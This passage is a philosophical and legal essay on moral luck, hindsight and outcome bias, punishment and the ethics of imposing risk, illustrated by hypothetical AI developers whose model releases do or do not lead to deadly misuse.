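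The dispute matters less to how we judge A than it may seem. Moore, Hartman and Otsuka would blame B more because of the harm, but none of them needs to say that A's luck makes its release acceptable. A pure outcome-based judge would have to say that A did nothing wrong, which is a much more extreme position than belief in moral luck.

### What B should take upon itself

Even if A and B are equally to blame, it would be shocking if B's executives reacted to the deaths exactly as A's did. Williams's article, reproduced by the website Information Philosopher, helps explain why. Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Other people will rightly try to comfort him, but they would have doubts about a driver who accepted their comfort too easily. Williams calls this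 feeling "agent-regret", meaning regret about one's own action, often with a wish to make amends.

Williams also gives a test for how deep such a feeling goes. If a driver's unease would disappear once he learned that an insurer had paid the victim, he sees the accident as a cost that someone had to cover. Many accidents are like that. But if B's chief executive stopped thinking about the dead patients once the insurer had paid, their families would probably feel that he had missed something important.

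Agent-regret is weak evidence for moral luck, though, because people feel it even when they have done nothing wrong. Enoch and Marmor think it often comes from reasonable doubt about whether one could have done more. In their example, a hundred people will die unless someone pulls the right one of two handles. The other handle does nothing, and there is no way to tell them apart. Someone who pulls the wrong one might feel terrible, but she has no reason to wonder whether she was careless, and Enoch and Marmor think it would be irrational for her to reproach herself.

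The lorry driver is also a poor model for a developer that was at fault. Hill (2022), in *Pandemic Rule-Breakers, Moral Luck, and Blaming the Blameworthy*, criticises the philosopher Roger Crisp for a similar comparison. Crisp imagines two women who broke a coronavirus lockdown to visit their fathers in care homes, both unaware that they were infected. Linda infected nobody, while Ulla infected her father and caused several deaths. Crisp compares Ulla to a careful driver who kills a child and need not feel guilty. Hill replies that Ulla knew the danger and took the risk anyway. He contrasts a surgeon in the 1700s who never washed his hands, because nobody yet knew why it mattered, with a surgeon in 2021 who doesn't bother. The earlier surgeon may feel dreadful when his patients die, but only the later one is to blame for the deaths he causes. B is much more like the later surgeon, because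 it had the test results.

Susan Wolf takes a middle position. She describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even those for which one is not strictly responsible. Like generosity, it means giving more than justice requires. She would have outsiders blame A and B equally, but would expect B to respond differently. B's executives might meet the families, publish a full account of what went wrong and pay more than a court would order. If they refused, people could criticise them for refusing, which was within their control.

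As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Moore objects that if B should blame itself more, no good reason remains to deny moral luck. Darren Domsky objects that people not only wish B would blame itself more but also judge it to be more blameworthy. Wolf can reply that this judgement is a mistake, and that people confuse what B should feel with what it deserves. Her view seems to explain why A's executives should not feel the same as B's, without implying that A's release was any better.

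In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré gave a more general reason for people to accept the results of their actions. He compared acting to betting, and argued that because people take the credit when their actions turn out well, even if they were partly lucky, it is fair that they also answer for the bad results. Honoré called this outcome-responsibility and distinguished it from blame. He thought it was fair to people with an ordinary capacity for choice, because over time they gain more from it than they lose.

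This applies to B. If its model had helped to discover a new antibiotic, B would have put out a press release and earned money from it, even though the discovery would also have depended on luck and other people's work. If B would take credit for the antibiotic, it can hardly refuse blame for the deaths. But the comparison with betting assumes that bettors can cover their losses and keep playing. A developer that risks a pandemic stands to keep most of the gains while strangers suffer most of the losses, and if the possible loss is extinction, no one could recover it later.

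### Punishment as a lottery

The law often punishes B more than A, and anyone who thinks the two are equally to blame has to decide whether that is fair. Herstein's *Legal Luck* uses its title phrase for cases where someone's legal position depends on facts beyond their control. *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice* argues that since there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either. That would mean no longer punishing murder more harshly than an attempt that failed by chance.

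The philosopher David Lewis found a way to defend punishing successful attempts more heavily than failed ones without blaming anyone for bad luck. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), he imagines two men who each shoot at an enemy with the same wish to kill. One hits and the other misses. The killer gets a far heavier punishment, although both men are equally wicked. Lewis then imagines a society that openly punishes attempted murder by lottery. Everyone convicted draws a straw, and those who draw short straws die while the rest go free. In one sense they all receive the same punishment, exposure to a risk of death, and the losers are not being punished for drawing a short straw.

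Lewis suggests that existing law may work like a disguised version of this lottery, in which the crime itself is the draw and the man whose bullet hits loses. Lewis does not claim to have proved that such a lottery is just. But if it is, a legal system can punish equal wrongdoers differently and still treat them equally.

Suppose the law sends executives to prison for twenty years if a reckless release causes deaths, and does nothing otherwise. The executives of A and B each faced a 2 per cent chance of prison, or an expected sentence of about five months. C's executives faced a 40 per cent chance, or an expected sentence of eight years. So the lottery punishes C twenty times as severely, even though C was lucky. The court must still decide whether a release was reckless, but it doesn't need to know whether the risk was 2 per cent or 3 per cent, because the chance of prison automatically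 matches the chance of deaths, which is an advantage when the risk is hard to estimate.

Many people would think the open lottery unjust, because a court would imprison one person and free another who deserved exactly the same. If it is unjust, the disguised version seems no better. People may accept the disguised version only because they do not notice that it is a lottery.

The lottery also works less well as the possible harm grows, because no prison sentence can be longer than life. If B's executives have forty years left to live, a 2 per cent chance of life imprisonment is an expected sentence of less than ten months, whether the release put ten people or ten million at risk. Once the sentence is life, the expected penalty can still rise with the probability of disaster, but not with the size of the disaster.

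When the disaster is extinction, the lottery fails completely, because no court would be left to punish the loser. The developer's executives would lose their own lives, but that would not punish them for recklessness, because everyone else would die too, including the staff of rival companies that had refused to take the risk.

Lewis's open lottery could avoid this problem, because a court could hold the draw soon after a dangerous release, while everyone was still alive. If the court estimated that the developer had run a 2 per cent chance of extinction, it could make the executives draw from a box with two short straws in every hundred. But the court would then have to estimate the risk itself, and the lottery would lose its main advantage. A court that can make that estimate might as well give every equally reckless developer the same fixed penalty.

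### Can success vindicate a gamble?

So far the question has been whether B's bad luck makes it more to blame. A bolder claim is that good luck can justify a choice that would have been unjustified had it failed. Williams defends a version of this view using a loosely fictional Paul Gauguin, who abandons people with a strong claim on him to paint. Williams argues that only success can justify Gauguin's choice. Gauguin has grounds for thinking he was justified if he turns out to be a great painter, but not if he proves to have no gift.

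No rule seems able to justify such a gamble in advance. Gauguin cannot use the rule that great artists may leave their families, because he doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule for people who are convinced they are great artists would also excuse painters who are wrong about their talent. Williams is just as doubtful about requiring the conviction to be reasonable, and asks whether Gauguin should have consulted professors of art. A developer is in a similar position if it thinks its release will be worth the danger because it is more responsible than its rivals, although it can run safety tests and consult outside experts.

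Williams also thinks it matters why a project fails. If Gauguin had been injured on the way to Tahiti and never painted again, his choice would have been for nothing, but only failing as a painter could have shown it to be wrong. Gauguin's case is a poor guide to C's because his success shows that he had the talent he was betting on, whereas C may have avoided disaster only because no competent criminal tried its model that year. That would show nothing good about C's judgement or its safeguards.

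Even Williams does not think success would give Gauguin a defence that his family had to accept. Nagel replies that, in that case, Gauguin's feelings about his choice may not be moral ones. If success justified him morally, it should have been possible to say beforehand that leaving them would be right if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he didn't. Nagel accepts, though, that results can matter in politics. He thinks the Decembrists, Russian officers who led a failed revolt against the tsar in 1825, would have been heroes if they had won. Because they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the troops who followed them.

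However, Nagel sets a limit, writing that some actions are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". Williams also sets a limit, using the example of a trustee who looks after money for young children. The trustee may not gamble with it, even if the children would receive all the winnings, and winning does not remove the objection. He could take the same gamble with his own money. A developer that risks a pandemic is gambling with the lives of other people, most of whom have not been asked. So both philosophers who made moral luck famous allow for condemning C, however well its release turned out.

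John F. Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis is a much harder case. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them. He chose a naval blockade and publicly demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. After nearly two weeks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed, in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported in *Kennedy* (1965) that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

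Admirers praised Kennedy for resisting the demand for air strikes and leaving Khrushchev a way out. Critics, including the journalist I.F. Stone, thought Kennedy had risked war for prestige when he could have tried private diplomacy first. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had favoured an air strike, later attributed the result to "plain dumb luck".

Like a run of clean releases, the peaceful ending is weak evidence of how large the risk was. Peace had a 50 to 67 per cent chance if Kennedy's odds were right, and a 99 per cent chance if the true risk of war was only 1 per cent. The outcome therefore favours the lower figure by no more than about 2 to 1. Kennedy's figure is also only a belief, reported second-hand, and it was for war, not specifically nuclear war. Decades later, Americans learned that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, and that a submarine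 harassed by the US Navy had carried a nuclear torpedo. These facts make the crisis look more dangerous in hindsight, but they can count against Kennedy's judgement only if he had evidence of them or should have allowed for them.

The most important question is what would have happened if Kennedy had done something else. Suppose the blockade carried a one in three chance of war. If leaving the missiles in place carried a 30 per cent chance, the blockade added only about 3 percentage points. If leaving them carried a 5 per cent chance, the blockade added about 28 points, and Kennedy would have needed an extraordinary reason to choose it. Physicists before the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, could at least calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere, but Kennedy had to guess how another government would react, and historians still disagree about the alternatives.

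Political failures need to be judged with similar care. Nagel thinks that Neville Chamberlain's agreement with Hitler at Munich in 1938 would still have betrayed the Czechs if Hitler had died soon afterwards, but it would not have been the great moral disaster it became. *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"* emphasises that people who want to do good must also assess probabilities and allow for their own fallibility, and gives the example of a civilised politician whose wishful thinking leads him to appease an aggressor. He is at fault for the wishful thinking before anyone knows the result. If he had assessed the evidence well and still been wrong, he would be much less to blame.

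People who say that success vindicated Kennedy may be expressing relief, praise or a belief that he was justified. Someone who thinks the blockade was reckless can still be relieved that there was no war. Praise depends on how he acted, and he might deserve it for his restraint near the end of the crisis even if he was wrong to start the confrontation as he did. Whether the blockade was justified depends on how its risks and benefits compared with those of the alternatives, given the evidence he had in October 1962.

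The same distinctions apply to C. A patient cured by a drug that C's model helped to discover has good reason to be glad of the release. C's engineers might deserve praise if they worked through the night to fix a fault. Neither the cure nor the repair would justify taking a 40 per cent chance of disaster. C's executives could, without contradiction, be glad that they released the model and also ashamed of it.

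Williams notes that people who regret how they made an ordinary decision express that regret by resolving to decide better next time. So asking C's executives whether they would take the same gamble again on similar evidence is one way to find out whether they think they were justified or are merely relieved. If they took it five times, with an independent 40 per cent chance of disaster each time, they would have only about an 8 per cent chance of avoiding disaster altogether.

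## Why do people judge by outcomes, and should they?

Moral luck is a puzzle only because people blame a careless driver who kills a child more than an equally careless driver who doesn't. Psychologists have studied when and why people do this, mostly by asking participants to judge doctors, drivers and gamblers. A jury in a case against B would probably think similarly.

People who know how a decision turned out can see the outcome as more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. They can also think a decision was worse after a bad outcome, even if they agree about the risk, which is called outcome bias. A juror with hindsight bias might think that B's release carried a 10 per cent risk when the evidence supported 2 per cent, while a juror with outcome bias might accept the 2 per cent figure and still think B made a worse decision than A.

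### Hindsight bias

The classic experiments come from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a sentence that presented one of the endings as true. That ending varied between groups.

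Students who did not know the result gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57 per cent. Students who believed the Gurkas had won gave the Gurkas 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent from those who did not know the result. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with roughly 80 to 100 students in each. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read a reported ending rated it more likely than students who did not know the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

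The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats as the most relevant, while those who believed the Gurkas had won thought it mattered much less. Similarly, an investigator who reads B's files after the hospital attacks might focus on the one email that predicted an attack on hospitals and see the fifty emails about other dangers as irrelevant.

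Raising one's estimate of a risk after an event is not always a mistake, as the philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias*. Suppose again that half of all developers run a 1 per cent risk of a fatal attack and half run a 10 per cent risk. An observer who does not know which kind B is should put B's risk at 5.5 per cent before the release and at about 9.2 per cent after a fatal attack.

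The results of Fischhoff's later experiments are harder to excuse in this way. He asked some students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and others to guess the answers of students who did not know it. Knowing the ending should not have affected either group's answers, but it raised their estimates by 9.2 and 8.7 points. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat his work, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, including a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues in 2025.

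*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) describes the experiment closest to a court case. The researchers played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice and debris could get stuck under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under the instructions, hiring the operator was therefore a reasonable precaution if the chance of a flood was more than 10 per cent a year.

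One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing before the first winter. The others heard nearly identical evidence at a trial after a flood, and had to decide whether the city should have hired the operator, given what it knew at the time. In the planning group, 24 per cent wanted to hire the operator, but 57 per cent of the trial group held the city liable for not hiring one. So a city that did what most reasonable people would have done could easily have lost the case.

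The groups were small, and the students decided individually, whereas a jury would discuss the case. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the planning group may have made the mistake, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. They call this "foresight bias". If people do this, a regulator who assesses an AI model before its release will avoid hindsight bias but may still underestimate the risks.

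Hindsight bias could also make developers spend too much on safety, because they would expect courts to exaggerate the risks they had taken. The judgment-proof problem has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Bigus and Georgiou cite earlier studies showing that hindsight bias grows with the severity of the harm, whereas the amount a developer can lose stays the same.

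### Outcome bias

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether outcomes affect people's judgements even when they know the chances. Twenty undergraduates rated medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated the doctor's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

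Success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points across all the matched cases. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no while one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher average ratings to the successes. The experiment was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). They showed different outcomes to different people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

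Baron and Hershey found a similar effect for gambles that people turned down. In another experiment, 40 students judged a man who had to choose between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. When he took the $200, they rated his decision at 15.1, on a scale from −30 to 30, if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. People could judge cautious developers in the same way. If D decides not to release a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one without trouble, people may conclude that D was timid, even though the rival was lucky.

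Outcomes also affected whom people trusted. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards. The student and the classmate would each win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix was unknown. In one version, the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. A black card suggests that the mystery deck is less than half red, so switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one. The classmate who switched after losing had therefore reasoned better than the one who switched after winning.

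Even so, 13 of the 29 students whose classmate won became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and only 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing. A government would be making the same mistake if it trusted C with a more powerful model because C's last gamble had turned out well, and the stakes would be much higher than $20.

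### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Outcomes affect some moral judgements more than others. For *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) wrote short stories that varied what a person believed and wanted, and what happened. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she thinks the heat will burn his hand, whether she wants to burn him, and whether he gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman asked 160 people how wrong such actions were and another 160 how much blame the person deserved. The table shows the share of the variation in their ratings that each factor explained.

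| | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| What she believed would happen | 62 per cent | 50 per cent |
| What she wanted to happen | 21 per cent | 13 per cent |
| What did happen | 3 per cent | 22 per cent |

Outcomes therefore had little effect on wrongness and a moderate effect on blame, and Cushman reports that punishment depends on outcomes in much the same way as blame. In *Mental states*, a review of this research, Kupfer et al. (2026) agree that people judge wrongness mainly by what was in the agent's mind. People who say that A and B did equally wrong things but that B should pay a much larger fine are not necessarily confused, since they may be answering separate questions about wrongness and punishment.

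Jenny is an imperfect model for an AI developer because she either expects to hurt someone or thinks there is no danger, whereas developers are more likely to be careless than malicious. Nobes et al. (2023) point out that most researchers have varied only intention and outcome, although negligence matters too. In *They should have known better*, one of the studies that did consider negligence, 341 participants judged a driver. The outcome only slightly affected how much they blamed her, but most of them chose heavy punishment only if she had been negligent and the result was bad. That is close to Jensen's view of careless drivers, and by that standard C would not be punished heavily.

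Cushman also found that when someone tries to cause harm and fails, people blame and punish that person less if something else then causes the same harm than if the harm never happens. This is strange, because the second cause doesn't make the first person's conduct any better. Cushman's explanation is that in one part of moral judgement, people start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. If a gang shut down hospitals using a rival's model soon after C's release, the public might direct its anger at the rival and be even more lenient towards C. But his experiment tested judgements of deliberate attempts to cause harm, so the effect might be weaker for careless developers.

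### Comparing the lucky and the unlucky

Outcomes affect people's judgments much less when they compare a lucky agent with an unlucky one. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) found that when the same people judged both agents, in conditions that encouraged reflection, the vast majority thought the two equally blameworthy. When different people judged each agent, the outcome affected their views on wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment. Kneer and Machery attribute this to how likely people thought the outcome had been. People who learned of a bad outcome thought it had been more likely, so they thought the agent more negligent.

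*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) studied this chain of reasoning in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. Harmful outcomes again made people think harm had been more probable, and they attributed more negligence as a result. So a juror who thinks B deserves more blame than A may think so because he believes B took a bigger risk, not because he believes in moral luck. He would be wrong about the risk, because the two companies had the same evidence.

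This weakens Moore's argument from people's anger at those who cause harm, since much of the anger seems to depend on a mistake about the risk. Moore could still reply that some people distinguish the two agents even after comparing them, and that a majority can be wrong about morality. Exaggerated risk also doesn't easily explain Baron and Hershey's results, because their students were told that the operation killed 8 per cent of patients and still rated the doctor lower when the patient died. Some of the students may not have believed the figure. But it seems more likely that people exaggerating the risk explains much of the effect of outcomes, and that their feelings about the result explain some of the rest.

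A bad result may also count against someone because it proves them wrong. Nautilus' *How considering false histories changes our moral judgments* describes an experiment in which a father, Mitch, reasonably believes that his young son will stay out of the bath. People thought worse of Mitch when he turned out to be wrong, even if the boy came to no harm. Similarly, a developer that promised nobody could get round its safeguards might look bad as soon as someone did, even before this caused any harm.

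### When disaster nearly happens

Near misses are harder to judge, because the good result can hide the warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) propose that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. In one of their experiments, everyone received the same data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People who learn of a near miss tend to rate the decision behind it favourably and then accept more risk. Dillon and Tinsley think this happens because the danger feels smaller, even if the calculated probability has not changed.

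This could easily happen at A. If a technician cut off a gang just before a hospital's ventilators stopped, A's engineers should learn that their safeguards had failed. But because every patient would have survived, the engineers might instead feel more confident about the next release. After several such near misses, they might be taking risks that would have horrified them at the start.

Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied reactions to hazards such as hurricanes and storms near oil rigs. They found that people tend to relax if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but take more precautions if they see it as one that almost happened. An investigator at the hospital could truthfully report that no patient was hurt or that the ventilators were forty seconds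 from stopping, and the second would probably do more to make A fix its safeguards.

### Is it useful to punish bad outcomes?

Judging by outcomes may serve a purpose, even though these results make it look like a simple error. Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman defend it in a 2016 chapter, *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck*. People can hide their intentions and claim that any harm was an accident, but the harm itself is usually easy to see. If people know they will be punished for the harm they cause whatever excuse they offer, they have a reason to be careful. Punishing someone for a genuine accident may therefore be useful even if they deserved no blame.

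Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, distinguish punishing a partner to change their behaviour from refusing to deal with them again. They tested both in an economic game where chance could make the outcome differ from what a player intended. Punishment depended more on outcomes, and decisions about whether to keep the partner depended more on intentions. This suggests that people do not treat bad luck as proof of bad character, since they would otherwise avoid unlucky partners as readily as they punish them. But Baron and Hershey's card players did let luck affect whom they trusted.

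Baron and Hershey accept that it often makes sense to punish people more for worse results. Like Richards, they treat serious harm as a clue to negligence, and they think a simple rule may set a clearer precedent. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them. A company's test reports and internal messages make its thinking easier to reconstruct than a driver's, but a developer that expects a court to read its files may avoid writing down its most serious concerns.

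People learn most from being punished for outcomes when carelessness often causes modest harm. A warehouse that stacks its boxes badly will have several small accidents a year, and each fine will remind its managers to stack them properly. A developer that takes a 2 per cent risk of disaster with each release will cause one about once in fifty releases. The other forty-nine will make money and attract praise, so the developer will mostly learn that carelessness is rewarded. Other companies could learn from its punishment only after people had died.

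Teaching doesn't have to wait for harm either. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people treat punishment as a message, and expect one that communicates disapproval without imposing any loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss. People may be too optimistic about this, particularly for companies with billions of dollars at stake. Still, a regulator that had read A's test results could publicly condemn the release and explain why, and A's rivals would learn what was expected of them without anyone getting hurt.

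Whether judging by outcomes is a mistake therefore depends on the question being asked and on what the person judging knows. A court can reasonably treat the deaths as a sign of carelessness only until it has B's test results. A legislature might still fine companies according to the harm they cause, but it would need to justify the policy by its effects on developers' behaviour.

### What courts and investigators can do

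Telling people to ignore the outcome does not seem to work. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge warn some of their mock jurors about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events could have turned out. With the warning, 56 per cent found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent without it. Earlier researchers had also tried urging people to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers, without success.

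Requiring people to write down reasons why a different result might have occurred works better. Kamin and Rachlinski report that bias fell in studies that required this, although no method removed it completely. They suggest that a court could ask for such reasons on the verdict form. Jurors in B's case, for example, might have to list three ways the gang could have failed before voting on whether B was negligent.

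Another proposal, from the legal scholars Wexler and Schopp, is to split the trial so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they learn about the harm. This might eliminate the bias, but jurors would probably guess that something had gone wrong, since companies rarely end up in court over decisions that caused no harm. A court would also struggle to find jurors who had not heard about attacks on hospitals in several cities.

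Kneer and Machery's experiments suggest that comparing the unlucky developer with lucky ones would be more practical. An investigator could give outside engineers the anonymised test results and safeguards from ten releases, including A's and B's. The engineers would rate each release's risk without knowing which ones had led to deaths. They might recognise some of the models, but they would at least have to apply the same standard to all ten.

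Investigators should also rely more on records from before the event than on people's memories. In 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students tried to recall their predictions weeks or months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had occurred. An engineer at B might sincerely testify that she had always expected an attack on a hospital, even though she had estimated the chance at 1 in 200 in her notes from the week of the release.

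Finally, investigators need to look at some releases that went well. As Baron and Hershey observe, governments do not usually set up inquiries into policies that succeed. An inquiry into B may well find that a tester's warning went unread. However damning that sounds, it does not show that B was unusually careless if unread warnings are just as common at companies whose releases caused no harm. In that case, investigators should examine the whole industry.

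## When does a risk that harms nobody wrong the people exposed to it?

Adam is sitting on a park bench. Behind him, Beth puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at him and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. Beth walks away, and Adam never learns that she was there. Beth obviously deserves blame, but it is less obvious that she wronged Adam, who has lost nothing.

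The patients in the hospitals that A's model could have shut down are in much the same position as Adam. Nobody used the model in a fatal attack, and most of the patients have never heard of A. Philosophers call a risk pure when it never leads to the harm it threatens and the people exposed to it don't know about it. A may deserve blame whether or not the patients have a complaint against it, but if they do, A is answerable to them and not only to a regulator.

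### Is a risk a kind of harm?

Philosophers who think Beth harmed Adam often use Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests, such as the interest in staying healthy. They disagree about which interest she set back. Rowe (2021) considers three answers in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* and rejects them all.

Claire Finkelstein argues that people have an interest in avoiding the risk itself. Other things being equal, people want chances of good things and want to avoid chances of bad ones. A lottery ticket is worth something before the draw, even if it later loses. By the same reasoning, a one-in-six chance of death made Adam worse off while it lasted, even though he survived.

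The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies this. Lex Loci (2013), a student law journal, summarises his argument. Suppose that prior causes determine every event, and that an observer knows all of them. She knows before Beth pulls the trigger that the chamber is empty. She could divide everyone whom people like Beth aim at into those who will be shot and those who will not, and nobody in the second group would have suffered any setback. Finkelstein replies that Perry assumes that only outcomes such as injuries count as harms.

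Rowe gives another example, in which Beth builds a lottery machine that holds twenty balls and fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. If the risk harms Adam, it must do so at some time. It cannot harm him before Beth switches the machine on, because there is no risk yet, or after a ball has come out, because the outcome is then settled. So it would have to harm him while the balls are tumbling. But suppose someone who looks after Adam's interests learns from a perfect predictor that number 13 will not come out. She would not pay a penny to stop the machine, which is strange if the tumbling balls are harming him. Finkelstein could answer that real people have no perfect predictors. Rowe thinks this reply makes the risk a fact about what people know, and he does not see how Beth's ignorance could set back Adam's interests.

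The 2 per cent chance of a fatal attack is an evidential probability, so by Rowe's argument it could not by itself have made any patient worse off. This makes it harder to say that A harmed the patients.

John Oberdiek appeals instead to people's interest in having enough safe options to plan their own lives, since a risk can take some of those options away. If Beth sets a trap on a path, Adam loses a safe way home even if he never goes that way. A might similarly have deprived patients of a safe hospital. Rowe replies that a trap is a physical object that makes the path dangerous, whereas an evidential risk may correspond to no danger. In his example, Beth mistakenly loads a blank that she has every reason to think is a bullet. On her evidence, Adam has a one in six chance of dying, but his bench is perfectly safe.

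The third answer is about respect. In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) argues that intentionally imposing a risk on people who have not consented can both wrong and harm them. On Rowe's reading of this view, Beth sets back Adam's interest in having others respect his moral worth. Rowe replies that Beth shows Adam the same contempt even if the gun holds a blank, so the harm must come from the contempt rather than the danger. Placani's account also fits Beth's case better than A's, because Beth wanted Adam dead, whereas A would have been horrified by an attack on a hospital.

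Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, concludes that risk is harmful in few cases or none, so its moral importance must come from something else. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a view like Finkelstein's but admits that it is widely unpopular. The majority seems to be right. If two people live equally long and happy lives, but strangers secretly play Russian roulette with one of them every week, it is hard to say what is worse about her life. She is much unluckier than the other person in facing those dangers, but also much luckier in surviving them.

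### Wronging people without harming them

Beth can still have wronged Adam. If someone secretly reads your diary and puts it back, you may be no worse off, but you have a complaint against them. Rowe accepts that Beth wrongs Adam and mentions two ways to explain it. She may have violated his rights, or she may have failed to treat him as someone to whom she owed a justification. She could not have given Adam a reason that he ought to accept.

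Judith Jarvis Thomson considered whether people have a right that others not impose risks on them. David McCarthy argues that someone who imposes a risk can owe compensation even if no harm follows. If A's release exposed 100 million possible patients to a total expected harm of $200 million, A would then owe each of them about $2.

Two dollars would be an insulting payment to a family that lost someone in B's case, but McCarthy's theory can perhaps allow for this. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend the theory against the objection that it cannot fit the ordinary law of negligence, where people pay only for harm. One way to reconcile the two is to treat a reliable promise of full compensation as a payment to everyone exposed, since each person gets a chance of compensation that matches their chance of harm. On that reading, A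 has already paid the patients by being ready to compensate them. But a judgment-proof developer cannot make a reliable promise.

A more basic difficulty with a right against risk is that almost everything people do puts someone else at risk. Driving to work might kill a cyclist, and visiting a friend when you have a cold might eventually kill her grandmother. If everyone has a right against every risk, people may do almost nothing. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis in a 2012 survey listed on PhilArchive.

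Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to avoid the paralysis problem. One is to say that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Defenders of this view must then say how low a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights, a question from Robert Nozick that the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* quotes. Nobody has a convincing figure. A threshold also seems to permit any number of risks just below it, although together they could make disaster almost certain. The other way is to let people impose risks if they compensate those they expose. But a driver would then owe a fraction of a penny to every pedestrian she passed, and finding them would cost far more than the compensation. Holm thinks the paralysis problem looks fatal to a right against risk without an adequate account of the threshold.

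Sven Ove Hansson avoids this problem by presuming that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, then asking when that right is overridden. He answers that you may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. When you and I drive, we endanger each other slightly, but we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. Even someone who never drives benefits from ambulances and deliveries. Like Beth's gamble, drunk driving is not part of such an exchange, because hardly anyone gains from a system that permits it.

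Hansson's test also gives a better account of A than a threshold does, because it depends on what the patients got in return for the risk. If A's model also helped hospitals to find and fix weaknesses in their networks, and A did what it reasonably could to keep criminals out, the patients might be better off in a society that permits such releases. If A skipped a month of safety work to beat a rival, the patients got nothing for the extra danger and have good reason to object. Hansson leaves "fair" vague, and people will disagree about which exchanges are fair. But that seems a smaller problem than having to either ban driving or set a threshold that nobody can defend.

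Compensation can help make an exchange fair. Endörfer sees it as a compromise between banning risky but very useful activities and allowing them freely. But it only works when someone can pay. Some harms can't be made good with money but can be repaired by people. For some of these, Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. A developer could help rebuild a hospital's computer system after an attack, but it could repair very little after a pandemic that killed ten million people.

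### Who can complain about A

If A wronged the patients, a penalty can express their complaint. They could demand an explanation and an apology from A, and might have a right to sue. If A wronged nobody, a penalty has to rest on deterrence or on A's fault. A review in Jotwell points out that deterrence cannot explain why taking the risk was wrong in itself. But a regulator who wants to prevent the next disaster does not need that explanation, and can fine A to change what developers do.

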